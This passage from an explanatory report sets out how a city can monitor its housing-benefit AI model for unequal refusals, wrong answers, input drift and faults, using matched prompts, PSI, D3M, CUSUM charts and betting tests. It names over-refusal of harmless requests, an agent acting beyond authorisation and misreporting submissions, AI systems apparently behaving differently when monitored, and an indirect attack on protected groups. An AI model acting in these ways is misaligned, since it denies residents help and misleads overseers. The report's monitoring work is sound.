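Khorramrouz and Levy kept the user anonymous and changed the group each request was about. They took 800 harmful requests, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve education or healthcare, and wrote a version of each for 41 groups defined by nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested Gemini both with its adjustable safety filters off and with them set to block only high-risk content.

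A model should refuse all of these requests, so here a low refusal rate means weaker protection. Among religions, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the lowest. Most models refused requests to attack transgender people more often than requests to attack men or women, but GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

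The team also tested 24 combinations of identities, such as Mexican men, on half of the requests. When one identity had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, the rate for the combination was usually close to the higher rate. In the version published in 2026, Khorramrouz and Levy report that an indirect attack aimed at groups the models had previously protected succeeded against Llama 3.1 in about 89% of trials. So even the groups with high refusal rates had less protection than those rates suggest.

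The prompts were all in English, and the three models are now old. The study also tested only requests that models should refuse. In a housing office, refusals of harmless requests could matter more. A resident who reports racist harassment by a landlord may have to quote the abuse, and if a filter reacts more strongly to insults against some groups, it will block more complaints from those groups. To detect this, the city would need to test harmless requests that mention different groups, as well as harmful ones.

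### Whether invented personas exaggerate the problem

People seldom tell a chatbot their life story before asking a science question, and a model may react to a caricature in ways it wouldn't react to a real user. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas, which depends heavily on the model and the task. They also found that newer models were generally less affected. These are the refusal rates with personas on the offensiveness task:

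| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2 13B: 87.4% | Llama 3.1 8B: 6.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen 1.5 32B: 17.3% | Qwen 2.5 32B: 0% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B: 0.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 13.2% |

This is good evidence that an old result can't predict how a new model will behave, but it doesn't show that greater capability reliably removes the problem. Refusals rose in the Gemma family, almost entirely because of the personas. Without a persona, Gemma 2 9B hardly ever refused. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the large gap in Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of its time, and not in the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

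Part of the improvement also comes simply from refusing less often, since a model that never refuses can't refuse one group more than another. Such a model can still serve groups unequally in other ways. In the same test, GPT-4 refused almost nobody, but it was significantly less accurate for less educated users on the questions about misconceptions.

Personas are sometimes more realistic than they look. Some assistants store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. People asking about benefits often have to describe themselves, because their income, disability or immigration status determines what they can claim. They also reveal things indirectly, through dialect, spelling or choice of language, and Li and colleagues point out that these natural cues could have stronger or weaker effects than an explicit introduction.

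The experiments justify checking for unequal refusals, but their percentages are a poor guide to what a deployer will find, because none of them tested a model that is current in late 2026 or measured how often models refused real users.

### Using matched prompts and real logs together

Li and colleagues suggest that researchers with access to deployment data could study how much these biases affect real users. The city's logs contain such data. To test whether language itself causes refusals, the city can turn some logged requests into matched prompts, which are identical except for one detail.

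Staff could draw 200 Somali requests at random from the logs, remove names and other identifying details, and have a translator write each one in English. They would then put both versions to the assistant under the same settings. Suppose the results are:

| | English version answered | English version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Somali version answered | 170 | 4 |
| Somali version refused | 20 | 6 |

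The assistant refuses 26 of the requests in Somali (13%) and 10 in English (5%). Only the 24 pairs with different outcomes help show whether language matters. The assistant refused 20 of these only in Somali and 4 only in English. If language made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about 0.15% of the time. So language, or something else the translation changed, is very probably causing refusals.

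If the assistant refuses 5% of Somali speakers' questions when they are translated into English, but only 2% of logged requests from English speakers, the difference suggests that Somali speakers also ask about harder or more sensitive subjects. The city would then have two faults to look into, one in how the assistant handles Somali and one in how it handles those subjects in any language.

Staff have to draw the sample from all Somali requests, not only the refused ones. Suppose the assistant refuses a certain question one time in ten, at random, in both languages. If staff retested only the refused Somali requests in English, they would get an answer nine times out of ten and wrongly blame the language. Running each version several times helps separate chance refusals from consistent ones. The translator should also keep the original's spelling mistakes and gaps in detail as far as possible,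 because a tidy translation could make the English version easier to answer.

Only the logs can show that people give up after one refusal. Matched prompts help most when a group is too small to calculate a reliable refusal rate.

### Refusal measures to keep for each group

The city can calculate most of these measures monthly and keep the counts as well as the percentages. It can repeat the written tests and matched comparisons less often.

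| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All refusals | Refusals of every kind ÷ all requests, including those that a filter blocks | A general change in how often people get help |
| Refusals by kind | Outright, partial, evasive, blocked and downgraded, each ÷ all requests | Whether the model or a filter needs attention |
| Over-refusal rate | Refusals of allowed requests ÷ all allowed requests | People with ordinary questions who get no help |
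| Failure to refuse | Prohibited test requests that the assistant fulfils ÷ all prohibited test requests | Weaker safeguards in one language or for one group |
| Residents without an answer | Residents who never get an answer ÷ all residents who ask | Whether people recover from a refusal by rephrasing |
| Refusals with a next step | Refusals that direct the resident to a caseworker or other help ÷ all refusals | Refusals that leave people with nowhere to go |
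| Detector errors | Share of refusals that the detector misses, and share of proper answers that it flags | Gaps that come from the measuring method |
| Matched gap | Refusal rate for one version of a set of requests minus the rate for the other | The effect of language or a stated trait |

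## Warning signs when correct answers are unknown or late

The city can count refusals the same day, but it may wait months to learn whether an answer was right. If the assistant tells a family they qualify for housing benefit, the family still has to apply and a caseworker has to decide. If the assistant wrongly says they don't qualify, they may never apply, and the city will then have no decision to check the answer against.

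### Late answers and missing answers

Lenders can wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and they learn it only for applicants who got a loan, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar gap in courts. If a judge detains someone before trial, nobody finds out what that person would have done on bail.

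Delay alone makes an accuracy estimate out of date. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decision, or the outcome itself, affects which outcomes anyone sees, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains. Even without bias, an out-of-date estimate can be a serious problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm set to go off when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, drops by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were available instantly, but with delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it never went off during the simulation.

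Missing outcomes are harder to deal with than late ones, because waiting doesn't help. Suppose the assistant tells 600 of 1,000 residents that they qualify and 400 that they don't. The 600 all apply, and caseworkers find that the assistant was right about 540 of them, or 90%. None of the 400 apply. The city's records would be the same whether the assistant was right about all 400, which would make its overall accuracy 94%, or wrong about all of them, which would make it 54%.

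*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves a general version of this for a model's largest errors, whose size can remain unknown even with unlimited records of the same kind. An assumption can narrow the range. For instance, a lender might assume that the odds of default among rejected applicants are between half and twice the odds among similar accepted ones. If half of those accepted applicants default, then between a third and two-thirds of the rejected ones would have defaulted. The lender can't tell from its records whether the assumption is true.

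Checking some of the hidden cases is better. Lenders usually test a model on people they accepted, whom an earlier model scored as least risky, so the test overestimates how well the model works. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using data on loans that a lender had approved at random. Random approvals cost a lender money, but the city can do the same thing cheaply. Caseworkers can pick 100 of the 400 residents at random and work out whether each one qualifies. If the assistant was right about 80 of them, its overall accuracy is about 86%, give or take three points.

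Checking the most informative cases first can save work. In Mansouri's experiments with known loan repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen this way, removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about large errors, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random. This method still relies on an assumption about the unchecked cases, so starting with a random sample is safer.

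### What each substitute can show

While the city waits for correct answers, it can watch risk indicators. A change in these measures may signal harm, even though they don't measure correctness.

| Indicator | What a rise may mean | Usual delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Wrong answers are costing people money | Days to months | Most people who are harmed may say nothing |
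| Decisions that staff overturn | Caseworkers are finding mistakes | Days to weeks | Staff may check few cases or trust the assistant too much |
| Repeated or rephrased requests | Answers are unclear or incomplete | Minutes | A second question may be a normal follow-up |
| Abandoned conversations | Residents are giving up | Hours | People also leave once they have a good answer |
| Poor user ratings | Residents are dissatisfied | Minutes | Few people rate, and a pleasing answer can be wrong |
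| Errors found by a model judge | Answers contradict the rules | Hours | The judge may make the same mistakes as the assistant |
| Changes in inputs | Different people are asking, or asking about different things | Hours to days | The right answers can change while the questions stay the same |

Complaints and overturned decisions are the warning signs closest to actual harm. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that they lag the fault by days to weeks, and that changes in policy, season or staffing can also affect them. By June, residents will have won more appeals over January's answers than over May's, simply because they have had longer to appeal. To compare months fairly, the city could count only the appeals won within 60 days of each answer.

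Signals from conversations are fast but ambiguous, and combining two of them can help. A resident who leaves after one answer may be satisfied, but if they phone the office about the same question within a week, the answer probably didn't work. Ratings are weaker evidence. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. OpenAI misjudged its GPT-4o update partly because of good ratings.

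A model judge can read every answer overnight, but if it and the assistant both learned last year's income limit, it will mark the assistant's wrong answers as correct. The judge therefore needs the current benefit rules in its instructions, and caseworkers need to check a sample of its verdicts in each language.

### Changes in inputs and the population stability index

Banks have long used changes in inputs as an early warning. If a model predicts default within 12 months, the bank has to wait a year to check the prediction, but it can compare this month's applicants with those in the model's original data straight away. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). With cases sorted into categories, it is

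PSI = Σ (share now − baseline share) × ln(share now / baseline share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the topics of Somali requests change like this:

| Topic | Baseline share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| Eligibility | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Eviction | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the model needs rebuilding. Under this convention, the city should find out why more Somali speakers are asking about eviction.

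*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. Lewis did not derive them from any definition of a harmful change, and they stay the same regardless of the number of cases or categories. If nothing has changed and the baseline shares are known exactly, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of categories and n the number of cases. With 10 categories and 50 cases, that is 0.18. In the paper's simulations of this situation, the PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of trials even though nothing had changed.

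They also object that the cut-offs miss real changes in large samples, because the index almost never reached 0.25 with 500 cases and a moderate change. This objection is less convincing, because they had set the true value of the index at 0.1, and a large sample should give a result close to that.

With three topics and all 2,000 Somali requests from a month, chance would push the index above about 0.003 only 5% of the time, so 0.137 is clearly a real change. With a sample of 30 requests, that limit rises to about 0.20, so 0.137 could easily be due to chance. Potgieter and colleagues suggest first deciding how large a change is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any category, and then testing whether the actual change exceeds it.

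An index calculated across all users can hide a change in a small group. If the Somali share of requests doubles from 2% to 4% while the English share falls from 90% to 88%, the population stability index (PSI) for language is only 0.014. That value is customarily read as no change, although the office now has twice as many Somali speakers to help.

A high index doesn't show that accuracy has fallen either. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, but their actual risk hasn't changed.

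The more serious weakness is that inputs can stay the same while the right answers change. Solozobov tested a combination of indicators on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the outcomes. The indicators detected every simulated change that altered the inputs, but none in which fraud changed and the transactions looked the same. A new income limit could likewise leave the city's PSI near zero while the assistant gave wrong answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, reports that teams still commonly use changes in inputs as a stand-in for accuracy when they have no correct answers.

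### D3M and disagreement among plausible models

A more selective approach is to look for changes that make a model's predictions doubtful. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases but can disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the data never settled the answer. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a method called D3M, for models that sort cases into fixed classes. It has three steps:

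1. Train: the team trains a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average gives the model's normal prediction.
2. Calibrate: the software takes a batch of cases from the original conditions that the model did not train on. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores, works out how often each set disagrees with the normal predictions, and records the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn what is usual.
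3. Deploy: the software calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases, without their correct answers. It flags the batch if the figure is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded ones.

For instance, if 90% of the recorded figures were below 14%, a new batch at 22% would be flagged as a likely decline.

The method's mathematical guarantees cover only an idealised version that can search every model accurate enough on the original data. They also assume that there are only two classes and that the correct answer for each input never changes. Under these conditions, and with enough training data, harmless changes cause false alarms at close to the chosen rate. With enough new cases, the method also has a high chance of detecting a harmful change if the highest possible disagreement is greater on the new data than on the old. If accuracy falls without such an increase, the method will usually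 miss the fall.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three sets of data where they knew that accuracy had dropped. The table shows the percentage of batches that it flagged, with the false alarm rate held to 10%:

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 38 | 25 | 69 | 93 | 99 |
| Everyday photographs, new collection | 40 | 45 | 74 | 91 | 99 |
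| Cancer in tissue slides, new hospital | 89 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Results for small batches varied widely between runs. With 50 heart-disease cases, an older method, Detectron, did better (82%), but it needs the original training data and must be trained further each time it checks a batch. Nguyen and colleagues also used records from seven hospitals to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Accuracy hardly changed over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more people over 85, accuracy fell and D3M detected the decline.

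These figures are probably better than a deployer would get. The team chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the declines in the test, which nobody can do for a failure that hasn't happened yet. The team also left out runs in which false alarms exceeded 10% on the original kind of data. A deployer could apply that check before launch, but might have to repeat the calibration several times.

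D3M also needs access to the model's internals, so the city couldn't run it on a language model it rents from a provider. It might suit a small classifier that the city owns and uses to sort requests by topic. Checking Somali requests in separate batches of 200 would keep the English majority from hiding a problem.

### Systems that act for users

If the city lets the assistant fill in forms and book appointments, a correct answer is no longer enough. The assistant might do more than the resident authorised, such as changing the bank details on a file when the resident only asked it to upload a payslip. It might also claim to have done something it hasn't.

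The city can detect both faults by comparing records, without waiting for the outcome of a claim. To find actions beyond what was authorised, staff compare the benefit system's log with the permission each resident gave. They also count attempts that the system blocked, since these reveal a fault before it does harm. To find misreporting, staff compare what the assistant told residents with what the benefit system received. If the assistant reports sending 500 applications in a week and the system has 488, then 12 families may be waiting for decisions on applications that never arrived. Staff need to call those families even if the cause is just a lost connection.

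The assistant's summary of its work is no use for this check because it may contain the same error. The comparison also misses actions that the rules permit but the resident didn't want, so staff have to read a sample of full conversations. Rao and colleagues warn that some AI systems seem to behave differently when monitored. Logs that the benefit system keeps outside the assistant's control are therefore better evidence than tests the assistant could recognise.

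### When group differences distort the indicators

Few complaints from a group can hide poor service. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared how often neighbourhoods complained about heating and hot water to a city's 311 line, a number for non-emergency services. Among residents of buildings in similar physical condition, those in some neighbourhoods complained much less than expected, even when they had such problems.

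The effect could completely hide the failure in Somali. Suppose 8% of the 90,000 English answers and 32% of the 2,000 Somali answers are wrong, and that English speakers complain about 2% of wrong answers while Somali speakers complain about 0.5%. The city receives 144 complaints in English and about three in Somali. The complaint rate is 1.6 per 1,000 requests in both languages, even though Somali speakers get wrong answers four times as often.

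To correct for this, the city needs to know how readily each group complains. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimates this from repeat reports of the same incident. After the first report, the incident is known to exist, so the rate of further reports reflects people's willingness to report. Similarly, if the city discovers that the assistant gave hundreds of residents the same wrong deadline, it would know who was affected and could work out what share of each language group complained.

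The share of answers that caseworkers overturn can overstate or understate the assistant's errors. If they overturn 6% of the English answers they review and 3% of the Somali ones, the assistant may be better in Somali, or staff who rely on machine translation may be missing its mistakes. Staff who distrust one group's claims might also overturn correct answers. To check, a second caseworker who reads the language can decide a random sample of cases again, including ones where the first caseworker kept the assistant's answer, without seeing that answer or the earlier decision.

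Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that measuring a gap between groups only among accepted people misses any gap among those rejected. If the assistant wrongly discourages more Somali speakers than English speakers from applying, the applications the office receives won't show it.

### Choosing a short list

No team can watch every indicator for every group. Starting from the available data also tends to favour what is easy to count. Naveed and colleagues found that research and practice pay much more attention to technical matters, such as accuracy and drift, than to responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. The city could start from plausible harms instead. For each one, it would name an early sign, a later measure that can confirm the problem, a person responsible, and a baseline:

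| Harm | Early sign | Later confirmation | Owner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families who qualify are told they don't | More residents ask for a caseworker after a "no" | Caseworkers decide a random sample of those cases | Benefits manager | The same language's last accepted level |
| Answers follow old rules | Wrong answers to fixed questions on the day a rule changes | Decisions that staff overturn | Policy officer | No wrong answers |
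| Somali speakers give up | Abandoned conversations followed by a phone call | Interviews in Somali with a sample of users | Head of language services | Somali figures from earlier months, and English figures |
| Applications never arrive | Reported submissions with no matching record | Late claims traced to missing forms | Digital services manager | No missing records |

The early sign and the confirming measure should have different weaknesses. If both depend on residents complaining, both will miss problems affecting a group that rarely complains. The owner needs the power to act on the problem, for example by sending a type of question to caseworkers.

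Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A manager with a target for fewer complaints could meet it by making the complaint form harder to find. The random sample of "no" answers would still reveal the mistakes if someone other than that manager drew it.

Once confirmed results arrive, staff can check for each group whether each early sign changed before the problem was confirmed. A sign that worked for English speakers but did not change during a confirmed failure in Somali needs replacing for the Somali group, even if it is still useful for everyone else.

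## Deciding when a change is large enough to raise an alarm

Every measure the city watches varies a little from month to month, so the city needs a rule for which changes to report to a person. The rule has to test whether a change is real or due to chance, and whether it is large enough to matter.

Whether a change is real and whether it needs urgent action are separate questions. Suppose English refusals rise from 2.0% to 2.2% between two months with 90,000 requests each. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time, so the rise is almost certainly real, but the city might decide it can wait. Now suppose the assistant usually refuses 4% of Somali questions about eviction but refuses 4 of the latest 50. The rate has doubled and someone could lose a home, but four or more refusals would occur about 14% of the time even if nothing had changed.

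An ordinary statistical test assesses only whether chance could plausibly explain a change. With more data, it can detect smaller changes, but this doesn't make them more harmful. Staff therefore have to judge how much harm justifies an alarm.

### Decline beyond a margin and failure to meet a standard

Dolin and colleagues build the decision about when to raise an alarm into two tests. The decline test compares current performance with performance before deployment, and raises an alarm only if the data show a fall greater than a tolerated margin. The specification test raises an alarm if the data show that performance is below a fixed minimum, regardless of past performance.

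Suppose 88% of 400 reviewed Somali answers were correct before launch, and 78% of a later 400 are correct. The city tolerates a fall of 5 points and requires at least 80% of answers to be correct. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is 2.6 points for the change between the two samples. The 10-point fall exceeds the tolerance by 5 points, or 1.9 standard errors. That is above the 1.64 required for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the decline test raises an alarm. The specification test does not, because the current figure is only 2 points below the minimum, which is about one standard error for a single sample. The city needs both tests because only the specification test can detect service that has been poor since launch.

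Both tests start by assuming that the system is acceptable. Dolin and colleagues recommend the decline test for demonstrating sustained performance, but the test as they define it can't do that for a small group, because it could easily miss a large fall. A city that wants proof of adequate service has to start from the opposite assumption and require the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum.

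Few makers of medical AI seem to plan for any such testing. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found a plan for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The review studied gaps in reporting, so some other makers may have had plans they did not publish. In 2025 draft guidance quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

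### Correcting for many groups

Testing 20 independent groups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A city that runs these tests every month can expect about 12 false alarms a year.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of checks. Staff test each of the 20 groups at 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month to 5% at most, even if the groups overlap. This makes real changes harder to detect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a fall in Somali accuracy from 88% to 68%, caseworkers would have to review about 121 cases a month instead of 64. The city could also divide the 5% unequally, allowing 2% for Somali speakers, who have the most to lose, and splitting the other 3% among the remaining 19 groups.

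A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported changes that are false. It uses each group's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, staff rank the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest and give each a limit of 5% × rank ÷ number of groups. They report the last group whose p-value is within its limit and every group ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7%, 0.9% and 4%, and the rest are above 5%. The first five limits are 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75%, 1% and 1.25%, so staff report four groups. With Bonferroni, they would report only one.

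This suits a team that has time to investigate several alarms and can accept a few false ones. For monitoring that continues indefinitely, Dolin and colleagues point to two related procedures, SAFFRON for tests that arrive one after another and e-BH for evidence from the betting tests described below.

### Why repeated looks invalidate an ordinary test

An ordinary significance test is valid when staff fix the sample size in advance and test once. If they test every week and stop at the first significant result, the overall probability of a false alarm rises with each test.

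Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes/no data with a constant true rate of 60%. They calculated an ordinary lower bound for the rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong that often when calculated once, but when they recalculated it as data came in, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

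Staff can divide the error allowance among the looks, but they seldom know how many looks there will be. One scheme halves the allowance at each look, so a team that starts with 5% has only about 0.005% for the tenth. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, intervals built this way did not shrink as data accumulated. A scheme that reduced the allowance more slowly did better, but a betting method was still more precise.

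Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, found the same problem when they compared groups in credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch without a correction sometimes gave a false alarm in more than half the runs. Halving the allowed false-alarm rate with each test reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

### A cumulative-sum chart for Somali refusals

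A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids the problem by adding up evidence across cases. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major field use of the version for yes/no outcomes was to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved from an acceptable level.

To set up a chart, the city chooses a baseline, here 4% of Somali requests refused, and a rate that it particularly wants to detect, here 8%. At 2,000 requests a month, the difference is 80 extra refusals. Each request then changes a running sum by the logarithm of how much likelier its outcome is at 8% than at 4%:

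refusal: ln(0.08 / 0.04) = +0.693

answer: ln(0.92 / 0.96) = −0.043

The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 5. After a single refusal, 17 answers in a row bring the sum back to zero. Eight refusals in a row would set off the alarm, as would 10 among 50 requests. Because the sum can't go below zero, months of good service don't delay the alarm when service gets worse.

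A standard approximation gives the average number of requests before an alarm:

(e^(−ωh) − 1 + ωh) / (ωμ)

Here h is the limit of 5, μ is the average step at the true refusal rate, and ω is the nonzero number that makes the average of e^(−ω × step) equal to 1. The value of ω is −1 at the 4% baseline, 1 at 8% and about 2.5 at 12%. At 8%, for example, the average step is about 0.0163, and the formula gives 246 requests.

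The table converts the results to days, at about 67 requests a day. For comparison, it includes a simpler rule that raises an alarm on any day with eight or more refusals.

| True refusal rate | Cumulative-sum chart | Daily limit of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, so any alarm is false | 10,800 requests, or 163 days | 192 days |
| 6% | 710 requests, or 11 days | 21 days |
| 8% | 246 requests, or 3.7 days | 6 days |
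| 12% | 101 requests, or 1.5 days | 1.8 days |

The two rules give false alarms at similar intervals and detect a jump to 12% almost equally fast. The chart detects a modest, lasting rise much faster, because the daily limit doesn't count refusals from earlier days. Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, cites proofs that no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the chart. This holds only when the rates before and after the change are the ones the chart was designed for.

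The approximation ignores how far the last refusal carries the sum past 5, so the true times are somewhat longer. Staff can check them by simulation. Because the sum moves in jumps, staff may not find a limit that gives exactly the average time they want. In one extreme case in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), no limit gave an average between 400 and 800 cases.

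A small error in the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true baseline refusal rate is 5% but staff enter 4%, the chart gives a false alarm about every 2,000 requests, or once a month instead of every five months. One month's data can barely rule out this error, because 80 refusals in 2,000 requests give an estimate of 4% with a 95% interval from 3.1% to 4.9%. The city should use several months of data to set the baseline.

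### Tests that stay valid however often staff look

A cumulative-sum chart will eventually give a false alarm, and its alarm limit only determines how often, whereas an always-valid test caps the probability of ever giving one.

The test is usually explained as a bet. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the assistant refuses more than 4% of Somali requests. Each refusal doubles the money, and each answer reduces it by about 4%. If the true rate is 4%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 ≈ 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that in a fair game the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the bettor reaches 20, the refusal rate is probably above 4%, and staff raise an alarm. They can check the total after every request and stop whenever they like, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

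Taking logarithms turns these into the steps of the cumulative-sum chart (the logarithm of 2 is 0.693), but without the chart's floor at zero. If refusals are at 8% from the start, the bettor reaches 20 units after about 184 requests. If they rise to 8% after one normal month, the bettor has lost almost everything by then and needs about 1,800 more requests, or 27 days, to reach 20 units.

Two common methods reduce this delay. One adjusts the size of the bets to past results, so that the bettor risks little while nothing is happening. The other, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, starts a new bettor at every request and raises an alarm when the bettors' combined money reaches a limit. This procedure doesn't cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. With a limit of 10,000 units, that minimum is 10,000 requests.

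Chugg and colleagues apply betting to the gap between two groups. At each step, the auditor takes one output from each group, and the bettor's money changes by the factor

1 + λ(y₁ − y₂)

where y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, the money grows by half if the assistant refuses only the Somali request, halves if it refuses only the English one, and otherwise stays the same. The software sets λ from earlier results, so it learns which group is worse off. Halving the gap makes detection take more than four times as long. In a version for auditors who want to ignore small gaps, the bettor splits the money between two games, one for each direction, and profits only from gaps larger than a tolerance.

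Podkopaev and Ramdas track a model's error rate. Before deployment, they calculate an upper bound on it. Once the model is in use, they recalculate a lower bound on the live error rate as they learn the correct answers. An alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. They tested this on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the picture consistently caused an alarm, although it would probably confuse people the least.

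When conditions change over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to reflect a late rise in errors. If the Somali error rate is 12% for ten months and then jumps to 32%, the average takes more than three months to pass 17%. They describe a remedy, similar to Shiryaev–Roberts, that starts a new test at every step. But if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the remedy guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 steps apart on average, so each test needs a far lower rate.

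### Methods that adapt to harmless changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests for change by betting on how poorly each new case fits the model. For each one, it calculates roughly what share of earlier cases fit the model worse. If nothing has changed, that share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so bets on it make no profit on average. The older form of this test, a conformal test martingale, raises an alarm at any change, even a harmless one. *WATCH* uses a weighted form, which counts earlier cases more if they resemble the new ones.

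In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts seeing more young adults, a group the model handles well, the weighting prevents an alarm. Patients much older than those in the training data would trigger an alarm, and so would a new microbe that is especially severe in children. A second test that uses only the model's inputs helps staff tell which of these two causes is responsible.

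On three datasets, with a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, WATCH detected a harmful change after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803. When both methods instead aimed for an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, WATCH took 102 to 156 cases and the other test took 111 to 193, and they tied on one dataset. WATCH's large advantage therefore applies mainly to the stricter 1% guarantee. The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted a necessary assumption from a theorem, but Prinster and colleagues say that this doesn't affect the experiments. Dolin and colleagues object more broadly that conformal methods usually assume the order of cases carries no information. In hospitals, treatments, sites and dates often make cases depend on one another.

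Staff can't list in advance every way that free-text outputs might change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a betting method that learns what to look for. In one version, a language model proposes yes/no questions that might separate recent texts from older ones, and the software bets on the answers. In a test on restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%, and the software learned to check for ambience. The method needs a reference sample from before the change, and 30 texts were enough in these experiments. It controls the average time between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one.

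Zhou and colleagues also monitored AI-drafted clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, from 60 days before a known model update to 60 days after. The adaptive methods detected the change faster than methods with a fixed target. But the change was largely an improvement. The new drafts were more concise, and clinicians less often had to restructure them or delete irrelevant material. Someone still has to judge whether the change behind an alarm is harmful.

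### Choosing a method

| | Fixed limit | Cumulative-sum chart | Always-valid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for large changes, slow for small lasting ones | Fastest for a change of about the size it is tuned to detect | Fast for a fault present from the start, but can be slow after a long quiet period |
| False alarms | They recur, and more checks produce more of them | They recur, at an average interval that staff choose | Staff cap the chance of ever having one |
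| Assumptions | A known baseline and a similar number of cases in each period | A known baseline, a chosen size of change, and cases that don't affect one another | Bets set before each result, and a game that is fair when nothing is wrong |

The cumulative-sum chart suits daily Somali refusals because the city has plenty of data, a fault could begin at any time, and an occasional false alarm does little harm. An always-valid test suits an audit of whether the assistant treats two groups equally, because caseworkers can stop reviewing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and a false accusation would do serious harm. A fixed limit is enough for something that should never happen. If the assistant gives one resident another resident's address, a single case should raise an alarm.

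### Seasonal changes

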